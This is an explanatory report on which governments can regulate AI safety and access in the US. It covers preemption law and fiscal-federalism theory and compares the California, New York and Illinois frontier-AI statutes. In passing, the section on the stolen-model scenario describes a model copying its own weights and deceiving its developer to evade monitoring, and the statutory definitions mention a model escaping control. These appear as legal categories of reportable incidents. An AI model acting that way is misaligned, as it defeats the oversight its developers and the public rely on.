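# State, Federal and International Authority over AI Safety and Access to AI

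## Which governments can make rules for AI, and how have they divided the work so far?

In the United States, each state can pass laws about artificial intelligence (AI), and so can Congress, whose laws override conflicting state laws. The president directs the federal agencies, and the country can make agreements on AI with other countries. So far, the states have written most of the binding rules specific to AI. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes federal AI governance as executive and voluntary, and finds the binding rules in state law and in laws for particular industries.

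The dispute over who should act concerns two aims. One is to make companies that build powerful AI take enough care to prevent it from causing a catastrophe. The other is to spread AI's benefits beyond the people and institutions that can already pay for it.

### Models, developers and deployers

Much of the safety debate is about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Lawmakers need a test that a company can apply to itself before it starts training, and they have mostly settled on computing power. Under California's SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full, a frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 (a hundred trillion trillion) arithmetic operations, including any later fine-tuning. This threshold is only a proxy for what a model can do and will become outdated, so the statute requires a state department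 to review the definition every year from 2027.

A developer builds or substantially modifies an AI system, and a deployer uses it. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) applies this distinction to automated tools that influence decisions about jobs, schooling, housing, loans, insurance, health care and public benefits. Under the act, a firm that sells software for ranking job applicants is a developer, and a hospital that uses the software to rank nurses is a deployer. A bank that builds its own credit-scoring tool and keeps it in-house is only a deployer. The kinds of companies that count as developers differ greatly between statutes. California's frontier developers are the few companies that train the largest models, while a Colorado developer could be a ten-person software firm.

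Rules on AI divide in roughly the same way. Rules on development apply to the model itself, no matter how people later use it. They might require the company to test the model for dangerous capabilities or protect its weights (the numbers that training produces) from theft. Rules on use apply to anyone who uses AI for a particular activity, such as hiring or lending.

Whether a rule covers how AI is built or how it is used bears on which government should act, because the two kinds of rule affect different people. A company usually releases the same model in every state, so one state's rule on how to build it can affect users everywhere. Rules on use tend to affect mainly people in the state that makes them. Colorado's act, for example, protects job applicants who live in the state and people seeking an opportunity there. Congress's main bill on the subject, H.R. 9925, makes a similar distinction.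 It would stop states from placing certain new duties on developers but would still let states regulate deployers and users.

The line between regulating AI development and regulating its use is blurry in practice. Colorado's act regulates use, but from January 2027 it also requires developers to tell deployers what a tool is for, what kinds of data it was trained on and where it is known to fail. If a federal statute preempted state rules for developers, a court that read "developer" broadly could invalidate part of a state law that its drafters saw as regulating use.

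### State power and federal power

States have what lawyers call the police power, the general power to govern, including to protect public health, safety and welfare. *Federal Preemption* (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023), a primer that three attorneys wrote for Congress, cites the Supreme Court's statement that the states have this power and the federal government does not. A state legislature therefore needs no special grant of authority from the US Constitution to regulate AI, but it must stay within the Constitution's limits, such as the protection of free speech.

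Congress can legislate only under powers listed in the Constitution. For AI, the obvious one is the power to regulate commerce among the states and with foreign nations. Courts have read this power broadly since the 1930s, and it almost certainly covers companies that sell access to their models across the country and abroad. Courts also infer from it a limit on the states, called the dormant Commerce Clause. Under this doctrine, they can strike down a state law that burdens interstate trade too heavily, even if Congress has passed no law on the subject.

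When state and federal law conflict, federal law prevails under the Supremacy Clause, which makes it "the supreme Law of the Land". This displacement of state law is called preemption. It takes several forms, and the bills before Congress differ mainly in which forms they would use. The examples below all come from Adkins and colleagues.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Express preemption | Congress writes the displacement into the statute | The Airline Deregulation Act bars state laws "related to a price, route, or service of an air carrier" |
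| Implied preemption | Courts infer the displacement from a federal law's structure and purpose | Federal law occupies the field of nuclear safety, so states cannot add safety rules of their own |
| Floor | Federal law sets a minimum, and stricter state rules stand | State laws on electronic payments survive if they protect consumers better than the federal statute |
| Ceiling | Federal law sets a maximum, and stricter state rules fall | States may not impose meat-inspection requirements "in addition to, or different than" the federal ones |
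| Savings clause | A provision that leaves certain state laws in force | Meeting federal boat-safety standards does not free a manufacturer from liability under state law |

Implied preemption also applies when federal and state law conflict. The Supreme Court has given the example of a federal law against selling avocados with more than 7% oil and a state law against selling those with less than 8%, which would make it impossible to sell an avocado and obey both. Federal law can also preempt a state law when obeying both is possible but the state law would obstruct Congress's goals.

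Courts have considerable discretion in applying these labels. In theory, a judge starts by presuming that Congress did not mean to displace the states' traditional powers unless it made that purpose clear. Adkins and colleagues show that the Supreme Court has applied this presumption inconsistently, and that lower courts disagree about whether it still holds when a statute contains an express preemption clause. Savings clauses do not reliably preserve state law either. The federal car-safety statute had one that preserved liability under common law, the law that judges develop case by case. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court held that because of this clause the statute did not expressly preempt a suit against Honda, but that federal law impliedly preempted the same suit.

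Courts have sometimes upheld state laws that looked certain to be struck down. A California law barred new nuclear plants until there was a way to dispose of their spent fuel. Only the federal government may regulate nuclear safety, but the Supreme Court upheld the law in 1983 because it accepted that the state's concern was economic.

Preemption requires a federal law. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), which surveys American state laws for comparison, concludes that state AI laws are generally safe from preemption unless Congress passes a law, whatever the president orders. However, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer-protection agency, has since proposed that existing federal law already preempts some state AI rules by implication.

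### Who enforces state law

Under California's SB 53, only the attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, can seek civil penalties, which can reach $1 million per violation. The Office of Emergency Services receives companies' reports of critical safety incidents. The law also gives employees who work on the risk of such incidents a narrow right to sue if a frontier developer punishes them for raising the alarm. If the employee shows that the disclosure contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way regardless.

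Colorado's arrangement is similar. According to the official summary in the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), the attorney general enforces the act and, until 2030, must first give a company 60 days to fix any violation that can be fixed. The act creates no new right for individuals to sue, an omission that the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil-liberties group, criticizes in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*. People can still sue under older discrimination law, and the act specifies how courts should divide fault between developer and deployer in those cases.

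Someone harmed by an AI system may be able to sue under state common law, even in a state with no AI statute. Whether a federal law would block such a suit can depend on the law's exact wording. The Supreme Court normally reads a federal ban on state "requirements" as covering common-law duties, but it read the federal boat-safety statute's ban on "a law or regulation" as not covering them.

State law also binds local governments. SB 53 overrides any rule that a California city or county has adopted since the start of 2025 on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, though California does not want Congress to override state law in a similar way.

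### What an international agreement can bind

The Supremacy Clause covers treaties as well as federal statutes, so a treaty can override state law. Such a treaty is hard to get because the president needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate. Many treaties also have no direct force in American courts until Congress passes a law to carry them out. The Constitution forbids states from making treaties.

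Governments more often sign declarations. At Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union agreed that frontier AI could do catastrophic harm. Nobody can sue a government for ignoring such a declaration, and it does not override state law. Only reputation and diplomatic pressure hold a signatory to it.

A voluntary standard can still gain legal force through a statute. The largest developers had published safety frameworks, documents on how they assess and limit catastrophic risk, before any law required them. California's SB 53 now requires large frontier developers to publish a framework, describe in it how they approach national and international standards, and comply with it. A company that breaks its published commitments risks a penalty. If a company commits in its framework to following a voluntary standard, state law could therefore make that standard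 binding on it.

### Access to AI and fair treatment by AI

Equitable access means that people have a fair chance to use AI systems and computing power, and to get training in AI skills, whatever their income, location or institution. SB 53 sets up a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster meant to support "equitable innovation by expanding access to computational resources". The cluster would help people such as university researchers who cannot afford commercial computing time. The legislature made even the planning conditional on a later decision to fund it.

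Fair treatment by AI is a separate issue from access to AI, since it concerns people affected by someone else's use of AI, who may never have used it themselves. When an automated tool contributes to a decision to refuse someone a flat or a job in Colorado, the new act will entitle them to an explanation within 30 days, a chance to correct wrong data, and human review where commercially reasonable. The act uses "access" throughout to mean access to the flat or the job rather than to AI.

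A state can widen access to AI without ensuring that AI treats people fairly, and vice versa. It could give every student a free AI tutor and do nothing about biased hiring software, or regulate hiring software strictly while its rural colleges went without computing power. Widening access mostly takes money, while ensuring fair treatment mostly takes rules. Both are often called "equity", but a claim that states are good or bad at equity usually applies to only one of the two.

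### Who has acted since July 2025

In the summer of 2025, a budget bill before the Senate contained a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, but senators voted 99–1 to strike it, according to Inside Privacy. States continued to legislate on AI. MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026) counts hundreds of state AI laws, but most of them set up study committees, offer guidance to schools or otherwise put no mandates on developers or deployers. Few address catastrophic risk. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank, covers California, New York and Illinois, which had each enacted such a law by October 2026.

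Federal pressure does not seem to have slowed state AI legislation much. AP's *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* reported in June 2026 that state legislators, including Republicans, had introduced more AI bills than the year before. But the bills had become narrower after governors vetoed or otherwise stopped broader ones.

Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that the main federal attempts to override state AI laws over the past year were an executive order, a policy framework and a proposed agency statement, none of them a statute. Two members of the House, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, have tried legislation instead. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported their draft in early June, and it had become a numbered bill by late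 July, when Restrepo's *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (2026) described it. At the end of November the bill had not become law and was being rewritten, and a new Democratic majority was due to take over the House in January 2027.

The table lists the main state and federal steps up to the start of December 2026.

| Date | Who acted | What happened | Legal status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 July 2025 | Federal: Senate | Struck a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from the budget bill | Amendment to a bill | Inside Privacy |
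| 29 September 2025 | State: California | Enacted SB 53 on frontier AI safety, in force since 1 January 2026 | Binding law | *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* |
| 11 December 2025 | Federal: president | Ordered a task force to challenge state AI laws in court | Executive order | Broadband Breakfast |
| December 2025 | State: New York | Enacted the RAISE Act on frontier AI safety | Binding law | *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* |
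| 20 March 2026 | Federal: White House | Asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" | Recommendation | Broadband Breakfast |
| 14 May 2026 | State: Colorado | Replaced its 2024 AI act with narrower rules on automated decisions | Binding law, main duties from 1 January 2027 | Colorado General Assembly |
| Early June 2026 | Federal: two House members | Proposed preempting state laws on AI development for three years | Draft bill | Roll Call |
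| 1 July 2026 | Federal: FTC | Sought comment on its view that federal law impliedly preempts some state AI rules | Proposed policy statement | Broadband Breakfast |
| By 27 July 2026 | Federal: two House members | Put forward the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 | Bill | Restrepo |
| By October 2026 | State: Illinois | Enacted a frontier AI safety law | Binding law | AEI |
| 19 November 2026 | Federal: Representative Trahan | Called for H.R. 9925 to set a floor that stricter state laws could exceed | Proposed change to a bill | Broadband Breakfast |

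## What reasons are there to give a task to a state, a nation or an international body?

Most of the theory comes from fiscal federalism, the branch of economics that studies which level of government should levy which taxes and fund which services. Economists and lawyers later applied it to pollution, which is closer to AI safety because activity in one place can harm people in another. Their arguments depend on where a policy's benefits and costs fall.

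### The decentralization theorem and its limits

The economist Wallace Oates stated the decentralization theorem in his 1972 book *Fiscal Federalism*. It applies to a public service that benefits only the people in the area that provides it and costs the same whichever government provides it. Under the theorem, letting each local government choose the best level for its own residents is at least as efficient as having the central government provide one uniform level everywhere, and it is more efficient if people in different areas want different amounts.

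Each of these assumptions can fail. A central government may do the job more cheaply, for instance if fifty states would otherwise compete for the same few experts. A national program need not be uniform, because Congress can let it vary from place to place. A local government may serve a powerful employer instead of its residents. For AI, the assumption most likely to fail is that the effects stay inside the area.

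Oates (2001), in *A Reconsideration of Environmental Federalism*, sorts pollution by how far its effects travel. Qᵢ is environmental quality in place i, eᵢ is the emissions there, and E is total emissions across all places.

- Qᵢ = g(eᵢ). Quality depends only on the place's own emissions, as is roughly true of drinking water. Each place should set its own standard.
- Qᵢ = f(E). Quality depends on the total. A ton of carbon dioxide has the same effect wherever it is emitted, so no place controls its own climate. A central government should set the standard, and for climate change the solution has to be global.
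- Qᵢ = h(e₁, e₂, …, eₙ). Quality depends on who emits how much and where, as with acid rain or a polluted river. Oates considers this the most common case and the most complicated. It usually calls for some central action, but a uniform national standard is inefficient because the best level of control differs from place to place.

The risk of catastrophe from a frontier model looks most like carbon dioxide, because people in Ohio are exposed to whatever the least careful developer does, wherever that developer is. Biased tenant-screening software looks more like drinking water, since the people it harms mostly live where the landlord uses it.

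In 1996 the law professors Henry Butler and Jonathan Macey described a rule for choosing a regulator, which they called the matching principle. Under this principle, the regulator's territory should be about as large as the area the harm affects. A smaller government will neglect victims outside its borders, and a larger one will make decisions for places with no stake in them. Butler and Macey used the principle mainly to argue that the federal government should return much environmental regulation to the states.

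The matching principle is based only on where the harm falls. A rule's costs can also fall on outsiders, and a government may ignore those costs just as easily.

### When a state's interest differs from the country's

Let b and c be a rule's benefits and costs inside the state considering it, and let B and C be its benefits and costs everywhere else. A state that counts only its own residents' benefits and costs adopts the rule if b > c, but the rule is worth having if b + B > c + C. Ignoring B and C, which are called spillovers, can lead a state to regulate too little or too much. The two cases below are invented.

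State A has 12% of the country's people and is home to its AI developers. It is considering a rule that would require more testing. The rule would prevent $300 million of harm across the country and cost $100 million, mostly to companies, workers and tax revenue in State A. State B has 3% of the people and no developers. It is considering a much stricter rule that would prevent the same amount of harm but cost $500 million. Developers and their home states would bear $400 million of that cost. The other $100 million would come from higher prices and delayed products, spread evenly over the country's population.

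| Invented figures, in $ million | State A, which hosts developers | State B, which hosts none |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit inside the state (b) | 36 | 9 |
| Cost inside the state (c) | 80 | 3 |
| Benefit elsewhere (B) | 264 | 291 |
| Cost elsewhere (C) | 20 | 497 |
| What the state does | Rejects the rule | Adopts the rule |
| Net value of the rule to the country | +200 | −200 |

State B's choice assumes that developers would comply rather than stop selling there. If they withdrew, State B's residents would lose the model, a loss that could easily exceed $9 million. Small states therefore have a reason for restraint that large ones mostly lack, because few companies would give up a market the size of California.

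SB 53 can fit the example of State A, even though California enacted it while being home to most of the leading developers. The largest developers were already publishing safety frameworks, so a law that made them publish and follow one probably cost them little. When c is small, even a small b is enough for a state to act. A rule that forced a Californian company to shelve a valuable model would be a harder test of the theory.

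The same arithmetic applies to countries. About 4% of the world's people live in the United States, so a Congress that counted only American benefits could reject a worthwhile safety rule. Moving a task from the states to Congress reduces this problem but does not remove it when the harm is global.

Spillovers are a reason for central control, but not always a sufficient one. *Fiscal Federalism in the Twenty-First Century*, a survey by Agrawal, Brueckner and Brülhart (2024), describes a model by Timothy Besley and Stephen Coate in which local governments neglect the effects of their choices on their neighbors, while central provision takes those effects into account but fits local wants badly. In the model, central provision does better than local provision only when spillovers are strong.

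Even strong spillovers can be a reason to leave a task to the states. *Revisiting the "Decentralization Theorem"* (2007) shows that if local governments would provide more of a public good than the central government, larger spillovers can strengthen the case for local choice, because outsiders also benefit from the extra provision. Frontier AI safety may be such a case for now. As of early December 2026, three states have laws on it and Congress has passed none, so people in the other 47 states get some protection from those three states' laws.

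States could also bargain with each other. Oates thinks this works best when each state harms the other, because each can offer to cut back. When a river carries pollution from one state to another, the upstream state gains nothing from cleaning up unless someone pays it. Catastrophic risk from AI also runs mostly one way, from the few states where developers work to everyone else. A state without developers has little to bargain with except access to its market.

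### Experiment, closeness, speed and insurance

The best-known argument for leaving matters to the states is that a state can "serve as a laboratory" and try social and economic experiments "without risk to the rest of the country". Justice Louis Brandeis made this argument in his dissent in *New State Ice Co. v. Liebmann* (1932). In that case, the US Supreme Court struck down a restriction in a 1925 Oklahoma law, under which a state commission could refuse a license to make or sell ice if existing plants met local needs.

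That last condition held for ice. Brandeis noted in his footnotes that freight was expensive relative to the value of the ice, and that ice melted on the way, so the trade was local. Oklahomans therefore paid for any price increase caused by the state's licensing scheme.

An experiment also has to produce results that others can use. In *Environmental Federalism*, Oates describes how state and local trials of emissions trading, in which firms buy and sell permits to pollute, informed the national program of 1990. Regulators can measure emissions and costs. Others could learn much less from Colorado's first AI act, because the legislature replaced it before its main duties took effect.

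Catastrophic risk is much harder to learn about in this way. Suppose that a state law halved the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe from 1% to 0.5%. The chance of a decade without a catastrophe would rise only from about 90% to 95%, so such a decade would be almost no evidence of whether the law worked. There would also be no comparison group, because people in every state use the same models. And if the law failed, people in other states would be harmed too.

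Supporters of state laws can reasonably reply that the danger comes from the technology, and that a weak safety law usually leaves other states no worse off than no law would, unless it creates false confidence or displaces something better. States can also learn without a catastrophe, for example by tracking whether companies report incidents on time, whether auditors find broken commitments and how much staff time compliance takes. So state experiments can show which rules are workable, but they are unlikely to show how much risk the rules remove.

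Agrawal and colleagues note that local governments can match policy to what their voters want and use information that a distant government lacks. Local information helps with decisions such as which rural colleges need computing time. It helps less with regulating frontier models, because the information a regulator needs is inside the companies. Voters in one state may want more caution than voters in another, but each state cannot have its preferred level of catastrophic risk while all are exposed to the same models.

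People can also choose between governments by moving, an idea that economists trace to Charles Tiebout. There is some evidence that they do. Agrawal and colleagues cite a finding by Spencer Banzhaf and Randall Walsh that people moved into areas where toxic pollution had fallen. Someone who moved from Texas to Colorado could gain better rights against an automated rejection, but moving would not protect them from a pandemic that a terrorist had designed with AI.

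States have acted faster than Congress on frontier safety. Agrawal and colleagues see polarization and gridlock as general causes of decentralization, and point to state proposals on immigration and wealth taxes that followed failed federal ones. Acting quickly also means legislating with less evidence, which is a smaller problem if legislators are willing to amend the law later.

Dividing power among the states can also protect against bad policy. If each state sets its own rules for hiring software, a bad rule harms one state and the others can avoid it, whereas a mistake by Congress would harm all of them. Rules on AI development are different because a company that sells one model nationwide has to satisfy the strictest state it is unwilling to leave. The states can therefore protect the country if Congress does too little about frontier models, but a lenient rule in Texas would not protect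 it from an overly strict one in California. Only Congress, the courts or California itself could lift that rule.

### Do states compete to be lax or strict?

Many people expect states left to themselves to weaken their rules to attract business. This race to the bottom is a prisoner's dilemma. Every state would prefer that all of them kept strict rules, but each gains jobs by being a little laxer than its neighbors, so all end up too lax. If this is right, states will under-regulate even when the harm stays inside their borders.

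Revesz (1997), in *Federalism and Environmental Regulation*, argues that the reasoning is flawed. We usually think competition between sellers is good, and a state in effect sells companies the right to operate there in exchange for paying its taxes and following its regulations. Revesz relies on a model by Oates and Robert Schwab in which states compete for mobile investment, which raises wages but brings pollution. Each state tightens its standard until residents value slightly cleaner air exactly as much as the wages they would lose to get it. In the model, this standard is also the best one for the country.

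The model leaves out spillovers, and it assumes that each state is too small to affect the national market and has suitable taxes available. A state that has to tax investment heavily to pay for schools will relax its pollution rules too far in order to attract more investment, and a state that subsidizes investment will make its rules too strict. Revesz concludes that competition could justify a federal minimum in some cases and a federal maximum in others. Revesz also points out that if Congress fixed environmental standards, states could compete by weakening worker safety rules instead.

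Historical evidence gives little support for a general race to the bottom. Oates reports that particulate pollution had been falling since the late 1940s, before Congress set strong national air standards in 1970, although emissions of carbon monoxide and nitrogen dioxide kept rising until then. After the Reagan administration returned some environmental responsibilities to the states in the 1980s, John List and Shelby Gerking found no sign that environmental quality suffered. *Dynamics of Regulatory Change* reports that nearly all scholars who have studied the matter also dispute that economic competition among countries produces a race to the bottom.

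The political scientist David Vogel has argued that competition can push standards up rather than down. In this "California effect", companies that want to sell in a large, strict market build their products to its standard, which makes it easier for other governments to adopt the same standard. Cars are the usual example. Manne, Adams and colleagues (2025), in *Comments of the International Center for Law & Economics*, count 17 states, plus the District of Columbia, that have adopted California's emissions rules. *Does the 'California effect' operate across borders?* finds a similar pattern abroad, where developing countries that export cars to places with stricter emission standards tend to have stricter standards at home.

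The effect seems much weaker for rules that don't govern traded products. Fredriksson and Millimet (2002), in *Is there a 'California effect' in US environmental policymaking?*, examined states' overall pollution-control costs from 1977 to 1994 and found "at best a minor role for California". A car has to meet the standards of the place where it is sold, but a factory in Ohio does not have to meet California's pollution standards.

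For AI, this suggests that the California effect will be strongest for rules on how companies train, test and secure a model, because training a separate model for each state would be very expensive. It should be weaker for rules on use, because a software firm can switch off a feature in Colorado and an employer can use different hiring procedures in Denver and Dallas. The race to the bottom should also be weaker if states apply their rules to every company that sells in the state, since a developer could not escape them by moving its headquarters. How far courts will let states do this is a separate question.

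Manne and colleagues object to the California effect itself. California has 12% of the country's people and 14% of its output, so it can make companies choose between following its rules everywhere and losing its market. Its rules can then become a national standard that Congress never debated, and most of the people who pay for it cannot vote in California. This is a serious objection, and State B's arithmetic shows how such a rule could do more harm than good. But the objection applies equally to good rules and bad ones, and people in other states get the benefits as well as the costs. Congress can also replace a state's standard with its own, though that is less reassuring when it can agree on so little.

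### Four tasks

For catastrophic risk, both benefits and costs spill across borders almost completely, so the theory favors a national rule and, beyond that, an international one. But this does not mean Congress should remove state rules before it has written its own, because a state rule has to be compared with whatever would replace it, which may not be an ideal national rule. A federal floor lets states correct a national standard that is too low, while a federal ceiling prevents a large state from imposing excessive costs on everyone else, so the choice between them depends on which problem is more likely.

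States have their strongest claim to authority over harm to local consumers. When a landlord's software wrongly rejects a tenant, the tenant lives in the state, and usually so do the people who would pay for a stricter rule. States also differ in how they weigh privacy and fairness against cost, and the decentralization theorem favors local choice when preferences differ in this way. Some costs fall on software firms elsewhere, particularly when a state requires changes to the product itself, so the case for state authority is weaker for duties on developers than for duties on landlords.

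Computing power for universities creates a different spillover. Students and researchers in the state benefit, but discoveries spread to other states and graduates move away, so a state that counts only its own gains will buy too little. Economists' remedy for this is a matching grant, in which the federal government adds to state spending in proportion to what the state spends. The right proportion depends on the size of the spillover. If a state receives 60% of the benefit from each extra dollar of computing, the federal government should pay 40% of the cost. The state then pays 60% of the cost for 60% of the benefit, so it has reason to buy the amount that is best for the country.

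A matching grant does not by itself make access equitable, because a rich state can raise its 60% more easily than a poor one and so will collect more federal money. Large computing clusters may also be cheaper to run than many small ones, which would violate the theorem's assumption of equal costs. Both are reasons for a larger federal share, or for a shared national facility, with states or universities helping to decide who uses it.

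The export of model weights is the clearest case against state control. If a hostile government obtained the weights of a dangerous model, the harm would fall on the whole country and its allies. Weights are also easy to copy, so the most permissive state would set the level of protection for all. If Texas banned an export and Virginia allowed it, a company could send the files from a server in Virginia. A state can usefully require developers to guard weights against theft, but the federal government should decide which foreign buyers may have them. Federal controls have the same weakness internationally. They can work alone while only American companies have the model, but once companies elsewhere can supply an equivalent, the controls need those countries' cooperation.

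## What do the state laws on frontier AI safety require?

California, New York and Illinois require the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report certain serious incidents to the state. The companies write the frameworks themselves. None of the three laws limits how dangerous a model can be or requires state approval before a model is released.

California's first attempt, SB 1047, was stricter than SB 53. It would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and required annual outside audits and a way to shut a model down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He objected that the bill picked out models by their size and cost, although smaller specialized models might be as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. SB 53 drew on the recommendations of a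 group of experts Newsom convened, according to Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* (2025). It kept SB 1047's safety plans, incident reports, whistleblower protections and proposed public computing cluster, and it still picks out models by size despite Newsom's objection. It dropped the ban on risky releases, the shutdown requirement and the audits. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reports that lobbying by the tech industry also weakened SB 53.

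Large parts of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also known as SB 315, match AGORA's copy of California's SB 53 word for word. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's original bill in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In March 2026 she signed amendments that brought it close to California's law, and Illinois followed in July.

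Supporters see these laws as a way to gather evidence for later rules. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report from the think tank Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues that acting too early could entrench bad policy, while waiting could expose people to serious risks. SB 53 deals with this by letting companies choose their precautions while giving the government information to check them. AEI also calls mandatory transparency the right starting point, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

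### Which companies have duties

A frontier developer is a company that has trained, or started to train, a frontier model. It is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Counting affiliates stops a large technology company from avoiding the rules by training its models in a small subsidiary.

Most duties apply only to large frontier developers. A start-up with $80 million in revenue that trained a frontier model would still have to publish a basic report on the model and report critical safety incidents to the states. However, the penalty clauses in all three laws cover only large frontier developers, so the start-up would face no civil penalty under those laws for failing to do so.

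The laws also define catastrophic risk in the same way, as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping its developer's or user's control, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

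| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | Illinois: SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 |
| Registration of large developers | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Safety framework | Large developers | Large developers | Large developers |
| Report on each newly released model | All frontier developers, with risk assessments from large ones | Same | Same |
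| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and attorney general |
| Employees the law protects | Those who work on the risk of critical safety incidents | No provision | The same group as California, plus anyone who reports a violation in good faith |
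| Independent audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Agency's power to make rules | Narrow | Broad | None stated |
| Who seeks penalties | Attorney general | Attorney general, or the office for registration failures | Attorney general, or the agency for registration failures |
| Maximum penalty for main duties | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
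| First yearly summary of incidents due | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 | 1 January 2029 |

### What companies must publish

A safety framework has to cover ten topics, including how the company decides that a model's capabilities have become dangerous, what it does then, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects unreleased weights from theft. The laws don't prescribe what the company's policy on each topic must be, so a company could arguably satisfy the item on outside assessors by writing that it rarely uses them.

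California and New York have nearly identical framework requirements, but California requires a company to describe how it "approaches" each topic, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the requirements as identical, but the difference in wording could give New York a better case against a company whose framework consists of generalities.

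Because a company can be penalized for breaking its framework, it has a reason to promise less. It can weaken the framework at any time if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

Developers must also publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model or substantially modify an existing one. Every report includes information such as the model's intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators. Developers may redact trade secrets and security details, but must generally explain what kind of information they removed and why.

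A model that the company uses only internally never triggers this report, because releasing a model means making it available to someone else. A company could therefore use its most capable model internally to build the next one without having to produce the report. For internal models, the states rely on confidential summaries of the company's risk assessments, which the company normally sends every three months. California lets the company choose a different schedule if it is reasonable, while in New York the state's office must agree to the change.

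### A stolen model under the three laws

Suppose a company called Alder, with $3 billion in revenue, sells access to a frontier model in all three states. On Monday, 6 March 2028, its security team discovers that someone has copied the model's weights. Nobody knows who has the weights, and nobody has been harmed so far.

Alder does not have to report the theft to any of the three states, because under each law stealing weights is a critical safety incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury". The 24-hour deadline for imminent danger also applies only to critical safety incidents, so a company does not have to warn officials of imminent danger from a theft until someone has been hurt or killed.

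The result could be different if the model had copied its own weights. When a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, the deception can count as a critical safety incident even if no one is injured, as long as it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to elicit such behavior.

Alder's other duties still apply. If the thief got in because Alder had skipped a safeguard that it promised in its framework, Alder has violated all three laws, though the attorneys general would have to learn of the theft before they could enforce them. Alder also must not mislead anyone about catastrophic risk from its models, and announcing that its weights are secure could violate that duty.

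At 9 a.m. on Monday, 3 April, Alder learns that criminals used the stolen model to shut down a hospital's computers and that a patient died as a result. Alder's lawyers might argue that the hackers caused the death and the theft did not. If the theft counts, Alder has these deadlines:

- By 9 a.m. on Tuesday, 4 April, it must tell the police or another suitable authority if the attack is continuing and more patients are in imminent danger.
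- By 9 a.m. on Thursday, 6 April, it must report to New York and Illinois. Their 72 hours start once it has enough facts to reasonably believe that a critical safety incident has occurred.
- By Tuesday, 18 April, it must report to California, assuming that the 15 days start when Alder discovers the death.

The initial report can be short, with the date, the reason the event qualifies and a plain statement describing it. All three laws exempt these reports from public-records requests, though officials can share them with other parts of government. The public might learn of the case only from the states' next yearly summaries, which are due around 1 January 2029 and must not identify the company.

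Financial damage alone might not require a report either. If the hackers had done $5 billion in damage without injuring anyone, the theft itself would still not count as a critical safety incident. The damage could count as a catastrophe if the model had carried out the cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, but perhaps not if the hackers had directed it throughout.

Requiring an injury removes much of the value of early warning, because a state can do much more about a stolen model before someone uses it than afterward. The requirement does spare officials a stream of reports about failed break-ins, and a company that has lost its most valuable asset will probably call the FBI anyway. New York's original bill would probably have covered Alder's theft in March, because the State Senate's earlier text counted theft of weights as an incident if it gave "demonstrable evidence of an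 increased risk of critical harm". The federal draft released in June 2026 would not require actual harm either, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026).

New York might be able to close the gap without a new statute, because the RAISE Act lets its office consider additional reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency. California and Illinois would probably need to amend their laws.

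### Which employees the laws protect

Suppose two Alder employees in California want to tell the attorney general about the theft in March, before anyone has died. One is a security engineer whose job includes managing the risk of critical safety incidents. SB 53 protects the engineer from retaliation if the engineer has reasonable cause to believe that the theft reveals a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk.

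The other works in sales and is not a "covered employee", so has much weaker protection for revealing the same fact. California's general whistleblower law would protect the salesperson for reporting a violation of SB 53, but Alder may not have violated SB 53, because it had no duty to report the theft. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies.

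Illinois protects more people than California does. Its special provision covers the same group, but its general Whistleblower Act also protects any employee who tells a government agency about a practice they believe in good faith poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. SB 315 adds protection for employees who report violations of SB 315. It is doubtful that these rules would help someone who works in San Francisco.

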